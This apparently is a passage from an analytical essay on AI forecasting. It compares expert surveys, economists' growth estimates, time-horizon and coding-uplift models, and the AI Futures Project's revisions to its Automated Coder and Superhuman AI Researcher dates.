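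The 2022 forecasts were much worse than the 2016 ones. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the researchers' median dates and none came later. AI had already reached some of them before the survey began. For example, the program Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median answer for winning at that level was 2027. Asking about things that had already happened may have confused people. However, about three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

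Alexander suspects that researchers chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, and moved their predicted dates later as time passed. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical median date moved three years later. If AI solves a problem in 2023, people who say "about six years" whenever a problem seems hard but not hopeless will look prescient if they were asked in 2016 and foolish if they were asked in 2022. On this account, the good results of the 2016 survey owed a lot to luck.

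### Famous problems in mathematics

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months after the survey.

The question's wording makes the forecast look slightly worse. The 2023 version, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was about solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", with a Millennium Prize problem as an example. Respondents were to count a task as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. If the 2024 survey kept that wording, AI may have passed the milestone up to a year before it produced the solution. Even without that adjustment, the surveyed researchers expected a wait of about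 29 years and the actual wait was less than two, a pace ratio of roughly 17.

Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. One early success doesn't refute that forecast, because events with a 10% chance are common. But the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys had also expected AI to take decades to master the Putnam and prove publishable theorems, and AI did both sooner. Although the three errors aren't independent, they are strong evidence that AI researchers badly underestimated progress in mathematics.

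The researchers' answers are also inconsistent. In the 2024 survey, the median date for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, twelve years before the 2054 date for solving a famous mathematics problem. That order is defensible, since a machine might outdo every mathematician and still fail at problems that had defeated all of them. But the 2023 respondents had expected the famous problem to take 27 years, until about 2050, so its date moved later between the surveys while the date for every task moved earlier. Different researchers answered different questions, and some of the movement is probably noise.

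### Every task or every occupation

The surveys also include a question about when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The answers are decades apart from those to the question about every task, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
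|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the 2024 dates.

Both questions include instructions to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to exclude jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Respondents may have imagined physical work when they read about occupations, or thought about adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name one of the last jobs that machines will take over. Thinking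 about particular jobs could make full automation seem further away.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asks what the respondents imagine the world will be like between the two dates. If both dates were right, then for about two generations machines would do everything better and more cheaply than people, including AI research, yet still be unable to do every job. Such a world is hard to describe, which suggests that most respondents had no detailed picture of the future in mind when they gave either date.

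Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents in which year the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the date with a 50% chance was 17 years away in the group that named years and 34 years away in the group that gave probabilities. The published date of 2047, 24 years away, combines the two. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the result depends on how analysts turn each person's three answers into a curve and how they combine the curves.

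The choice of respondents may make the dates later too. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less than they used to. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are later than the whole field would give.

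How people revise a forecast can help us judge it before it can be scored. A forecaster who has made good use of the evidence should move a date later about as often as earlier, because they would already have made any revision they could predict. The forecast date for AI doing every task has moved earlier three times in a row, by one year, then thirteen, then five. This suggests that the 2016 and 2022 dates were too late. The evidence is weak because there were only three revisions, the respondents changed from survey to survey, and the newest dates could be an overreaction. The date for AI doing every occupation first moved 26 years later, then moved earlier.

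### The LEAP panel's dates for AGI

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about AGI, using a stricter definition than most. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it can cost at most five times as much as the human labor. The panelists estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did.

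The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens this century, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' answers therefore suggest that AGI becomes as likely as not by about 2057, rather than 2050. An overall chance of 50% is 62.5% of the 80%, and 62.5% is halfway between the 50% and 75% points of the experts' range, so the estimate uses straight-line interpolation between the years for those two points. It is approximate because the 80% and the years are medians over different people's answers.

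The LEAP definition excludes physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person, so a system should meet it before it can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But the LEAP experts gave a later date than 2042, when AI Impacts' respondents expected machines to do every task. This may be partly because LEAP's question requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, and reaching agreement could take a few years. The two surveys also asked different people, and changes in question wording moved the answers in AI Impacts' own surveys by more than this gap.

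The panel has been raising its expectations of AI's impact. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it used forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale to rate AI's likely effect by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

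In 2026 the experts gave level 8 an average chance of 35%, level 9 24% and level 10 11%. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

The same people answered the same question nine months apart, so the shift is better evidence of a change of mind than the movements in AI Impacts' surveys. But the shift was small. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. The experts' forecast is bold if one takes the comparison with electricity literally, because electricity took about four decades to change American factories and 2040 is only 18 years after ChatGPT's release.

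### Economists' ten-year estimates

Economists have made much lower forecasts. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI, explains how he reached that figure:

- Language models could help with about 20% of tasks in the US economy, weighted by wages.
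- It would pay to automate about 23% of those tasks. This share comes from a study of computer vision, not language models.
- Automating a task would save about 30% of its labor cost. Labor is about half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 15%.

The first two numbers give 4.6% of tasks (0.20 × 0.23), and a 15% saving on 4.6% of the economy is 0.7%.

Erdil objects that the calculation assumes AI will have only its present abilities. He considers it a reasonable estimate for a technology he calls "LLMs, but better", but expects AI in ten years to do many things that current models can't do at all. Past forecasters have made the same mistake. In 2013 the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules, just before systems that learn from examples proved this wrong. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed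 what AI could and couldn't do, but left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions.

For abilities that AI doesn't have yet, Erdil recommends reasoning from the human brain. He argues that companies already have about as much computing power and data as a brain uses in a lifetime, so what they lack is an equally good learning algorithm. He takes 10^45 operations, a bound on what evolution could have used, as a generous upper limit on the computing needed to find one. Researchers have used perhaps 10^30 so far and will use about a thousand times more by 2030. That would cover three of the 15 powers of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, so if the algorithm is equally likely to be found at any of them, the chance of finding it by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the real chance is higher because companies have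 advantages that evolution lacked.

Erdil's examples of failed extrapolation are persuasive, but he doesn't give a comparable list of forecasts based on the brain. The most famous one he mentions, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, can't be checked for another three years. The assumption that each power of ten is equally likely is also a guess.

Acemoglu's case rests on what companies can profitably do with AI within the decade. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), he argues that most of the tasks AI can currently affect are of low value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. Slow diffusion supports his case, because even an impressive ability that appears in the eighth year of a ten-year forecast may add little to output by the tenth.

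In Acemoglu's formula, if new abilities doubled both the share of tasks AI could help with and the share worth automating, the gain would rise fourfold, to about 2.8%. Even if companies automated every task in the economy, a 15% saving would raise output by only about 18% (1/0.85). For a much larger effect, AI would have to cut costs far more or do things that people don't do now, such as speeding up research. Acemoglu's estimate depends as much on his assumption about savings as on his assumption about abilities.

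Other economists reach higher figures. Karger and colleagues cite a Wharton Budget Model estimate that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and an OECD estimate that it could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. Over ten years, the OECD's range compounds to 4% to 14%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, compared with Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.07. Both estimates are based on the same research on what language models can do, so much of the difference comes from assumptions about adoption and how many tasks are profitable to automate.

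Karger and colleagues tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, above the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The respondents then made new forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as a person could.

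Even then, the economists forecast annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050. At that rate an economy doubles in 20 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. They also expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62% now. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

Experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. So an economist who knew exactly what AI will be able to do in 2030 could still be very unsure about growth in 2050. A September 2026 paper from the Anthropic Institute shows how much the assumptions matter. In its extreme scenario, which Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030* describes, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15.4% that year. This is more than four times the growth that Karger's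 economists expected from AI that surpasses people at most tasks. The paper's five economists assign no probability to the scenario and emphasize that it isn't a forecast.

AI hasn't had large effects on growth or employment so far, but that doesn't settle which forecasts are right. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette, in *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), that AI's effects on the labor market to date have "very little predictive power" for the next five, ten or fifteen years. Economists might struggle to distinguish the extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year that Acemoglu expects from the economy's ordinary fluctuations, even in 2034, but an extra 1.3 points a year, the top of the OECD's range, should be detectable well before then.

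## How an error about yearly pace changes a timeline

Every forecast of when AI will reach a given level depends on an assumption about how much AI improves in a year. If that assumption is wrong, the date can be off by a few months or by two centuries, depending on whether the forecaster expects growth to compound.

Suppose AI's ability starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. After t years, it has gained 2^t − 1 units. A newcomer impressed by a chatbot expects a gain of 4 units a year. An equally impressed forecaster who is used to compounding growth expects ability to quadruple every year.

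| Years ahead | True gain | Forecast at 4 units a year | Forecast if ability quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 3 | 7 | 12 | 63 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 255 |
| 5 | 31 | 20 | 1,023 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 40 | 1,048,575 |

The newcomer overestimates progress through year 4 and underestimates it from year 5 on, as in Licklider's maxim. The forecaster who expects quadrupling overestimates progress in every year, so expecting a steep rate can't alone produce both errors in the maxim.

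The same errors affect predicted dates. AI gains 7 units in three years, but the newcomer expects this to take 21 months, and the forecaster who expects quadrupling expects it to take 18. AI gains 1,023 units in ten years, but the forecaster who expects quadrupling predicts this will take five years, and the newcomer predicts 256. Even a newcomer who expected a much larger steady gain would underestimate progress over ten years, unless they expected about 102 units a year, roughly a hundred times the true gain in the first year.

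Faster growth also shortens the period in which a straight-line forecast is too high. If ability doubles every seven months, a forecast that adds four times the true first-year gain every year is too high for only two years and nine months. If ability doubles every four months, the same kind of forecast becomes too low in less than two years. This may be one reason so many one-to-three-year forecasts have been too low.

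The experts on the LEAP panel expected even slower growth than a straight line would give. They forecast an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030. If the horizon kept gaining 1.9 hours every eight months, as they expected for the rest of 2026, it would pass eight hours in late summer 2028.

### Small differences in doubling time

Forecasters who expect compounding growth can disagree about how fast it is. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows 3.3 times in a year and about 145,000 times in ten years. If it doubles every four months, it grows 8 times in a year and about a billion times in ten. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and about 7,400 after ten. Both doubling times are realistic, since METR's estimates are close to seven months for the period since 2019 and four months for the period since 2023.

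An error about pace changes a forecast date less than a forecast level, because the wait for a milestone is the number of doublings it needs multiplied by the doubling time. Going from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, the longest METR has measured, to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 9.3 doublings. That would take 65 months if each doubling took seven months, and 37 months if each took four.

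An error about how good AI is today, by contrast, adds or removes a fixed number of doublings however distant the milestone is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the usual figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Using Google's and OpenAI's own data, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

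A 33-fold error is about five doublings, so correcting it would delay a milestone by 20 months if horizons double every four months, or 35 months if they double every seven. Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026, which is more serious because a slower pace would lengthen the entire wait. But four months is a short period, and researchers may give harder work to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

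### The coding uplift model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project switched from time horizons to coding uplift as its preferred basis for forecasting the automation of programming. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite horizon would.

The project's milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The engineers might still be helpful at that point.

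An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so uplift minus 1 measures what AI adds. The simple version of the model assumes that this amount grows exponentially until uplift reaches 20. If uplift is now U and this amount doubles every d months, uplift reaches 20 after d × log₂(19/(U − 1)) months.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
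| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |

The top row uses Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates. The next row uses a survey of Anthropic's employees, and the last row uses what Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible uplift.

The required uplift is also a guess, but it affects the timeline less than present uplift does. In the project's full model, it is 32 in the median case. Kokotajlo lowered this to 20 because AI can complete programming tasks less efficiently than people do. Using 32 in the top row would add only three and a half months, whereas lowering present uplift from 2 to 1.04 adds 23 months.

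Present uplift is uncertain because the available methods give different results and each has a known bias. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of the results from METR's repeated experiment with programmers, which probably understated the gains. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research as a whole, so the figure for programming alone would probably be higher. The average for Anthropic's staff was 4 in April 2026.

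Some employees report a much higher uplift. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An uplift of 12 would put the Automated Coder about four months away, even with the slower five-month doubling time. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

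A person can also give an honest answer that exaggerates uplift. If AI makes a chart in ten minutes that would have taken an engineer two hours, the uplift on that task is a factor of 12. But without AI, the engineer might have skipped the chart. Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that its eightfold rise in code per engineer "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

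The doubling time is no easier to measure. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this estimate to 3.5 months because the model behind the later figure, the Mythos preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who thought growth was slower.

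If employees always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, their answers still give the correct growth rate. But the two surveys may not be comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean.

Uplift could also stop growing before it reaches 20. If 10% of an engineer's original working time goes to something AI can't speed up, such as agreeing with a colleague on what to build, uplift can never exceed 10. To reach 20, such work must take less than 5% of the original time. The project's full model allows for unequal progress across tasks but assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all of them, so uplift in that model grows faster as the milestone approaches.

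The project made two other forecasts, one from time horizons and one from AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is less impressive because the forecasters chose the inputs to all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his values for uplift.

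### Will growth in computing power run out?

All these calculations extend a recent trend, which companies have sustained by using far more computing power and more researchers each year. Todd argues that neither can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. The computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, while chips improve by only about 35% a year, so companies have to roughly triple their spending each year. If the largest training run costs $10 billion in 2028, the largest in 2032 would cost about $770 billion at that rate, which is more than the increase in annual American investment in AI hardware since 2022.

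If growth in these inputs slows, progress is likely to slow too, which makes a milestone more likely to arrive in the next few years than in any later period of the same length. Suppose a milestone needs between 0 and 20 more units of progress, with every amount equally likely. Suppose also that AI advances by 2 units a year from 2027 through 2030, then by 0.5 units a year. The chance of reaching the milestone is 10% in each of the first four years and 2.5% in each later year.

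A slowdown of this kind also makes the median date very sensitive to the present pace. In the example, AI has made 8 units of progress by the end of 2030 and reaches the median requirement of 10 units at the end of 2034. If the early pace were 2.5 units a year instead of 2, AI would reach 10 units by the end of 2030, so a 25% error in the yearly pace moves the median by four years.

The AI Futures Project expects to become slightly more confident if its timelines shorten or stay the same, but perhaps less confident if they lengthen. Its model assumes that computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years, so a delay spreads the remaining probability over many more years.

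### Can AI speed up its own development?

AI that helps with AI research could instead speed up progress in later years. Suppose AI has already doubled the pace of research, and the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, measured at the original pace. The next two years' worth takes one year, the following two take six months, then three months, and so on. These periods add up to two years, so the pace grows without limit within that time unless something stops it.

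The result depends on whether further improvements get harder to find. If each doubling of the pace needs twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes a year, and research speeds up no faster than exponentially. A shortage of some input that AI can't supply, such as chips for experiments, could slow it further.

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is the main evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. According to Infobae, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps human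 researchers and does little research entirely by itself.

The result depends partly on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's internal index, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data are analyzed. With models from all developers, the speed-up is 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate its later gains. Other companies may also tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the lower figure could be misleading.

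METR's comparison period may also have been unusually slow, and the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public improvement came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about computing power for training, because companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

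An industry's revenue growth can speed up even when no company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times. If OpenAI started with five times Anthropic's revenue and grew 3.5 times a year while Anthropic grew 10 times, their combined revenue would grow 4.6 times in the first year, 5.9 in the second and 7.5 in the third, because Anthropic would make up more of the total each year.

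For the next year, there is more evidence that AI is speeding up research than that growth in inputs will run out. METR's report, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it, describes no significant limits from algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. METR is not confident about this, because its understanding changed several times during the investigation. Todd expects inputs to become a problem around 2030, which is consistent with METR's finding.

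### How the AI 2027 authors changed their dates

*AI 2027* has been followed by revised forecasts, each published with reasons for the change, so readers can compare the revisions with the evidence available at the time. The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. The table gives the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

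| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The move to later dates looked larger in the press than it was. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which follows a report in The Guardian, contrasts the scenario's date of 2027 for fully autonomous programming with a new estimate in the early 2030s. But 2027 was only the single year the authors thought most likely. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the Automated Coder, was already 2030 in April 2025, so that estimate had moved by about two years rather than five.

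Kokotajlo wrote at the time that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario, which agreed with the project's grading of it. The new dates also came with a new forecasting model, so part of the change in dates may have come from the method.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) similarly lowered the chance it gave to AI fully automating AI research before 2028. Its author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, and it didn't happen. The post also considers an argument for raising the chance of full automation by 2033, because METR's time horizons had kept growing quickly, but finds it weaker than the reasons for expecting later dates. Steady progress can therefore make both very early and very late dates less likely.

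The spring revision relied mainly on measurements. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised tasks and results from three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

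That last change is the closest to a reaction to a startling product, but it accounts for the smaller part of the revision. Going from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes to three working years takes 12.3 doublings. Shortening the measured doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by about 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one working year then brings it forward by about six more. The project's full model is more complicated than this calculation.

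The November revision was much larger, and METR's report on Anthropic was its biggest cause. If progress is twice as fast as the forecasters had assumed, the remaining time should halve. Halving Kokotajlo's remaining time, from November 2026 to the end of 2028, gives December 2027, which is close to his new forecast. Halving Lifland's, which ran until mid-2030, gives September 2028. That is later than his new forecast, so he must also have concluded that AI was closer to the milestone than he had thought, or that its progress would keep accelerating.

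Lifland and colleagues give reasons for both conclusions. One of their methods is based on AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments. If this keeps improving at the recent rate, without further acceleration, they forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027. They get mid-2028 by extending employees' reports of their own productivity, and late 2027 by extending Anthropic's data on the share of research tasks it has automated.

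They also ran their full model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. But fewer than 4% of runs reached that speed even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, so the dates are reliable only if the model still works under extreme assumptions. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later. They looked into why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion.

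A result that surprising should make a forecaster doubt the measurement as well as the model. If a forecaster initially assigns a 4% chance to AI having sped up progress so much, METR's evidence has to be 24 times as likely with the speed-up as without it to raise that chance to 50%. METR's researchers may have seen evidence that strong in the material Anthropic redacted. A forecaster who trusts METR's judgment can reasonably revise their estimate substantially, while an outsider has less reason to.

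These forecasters also became more alarmed at the same time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry" and notes that the most alarmed experts belong to a small circle. Several of them revised their forecasts after reading the same report, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that many of these changes were overdue because the companies had been describing the acceleration for months. He also worries that some people are overreacting, and he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

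The timing and direction of each revision followed published evidence, which counts against mood as the main cause. The size of the November revision is harder to justify from public evidence alone. The revised forecast may also be hard to grade. Since August the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, but in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. If companies or governments slow AI development and a milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, it will be unclear whether the forecasters overestimated the feasible pace.
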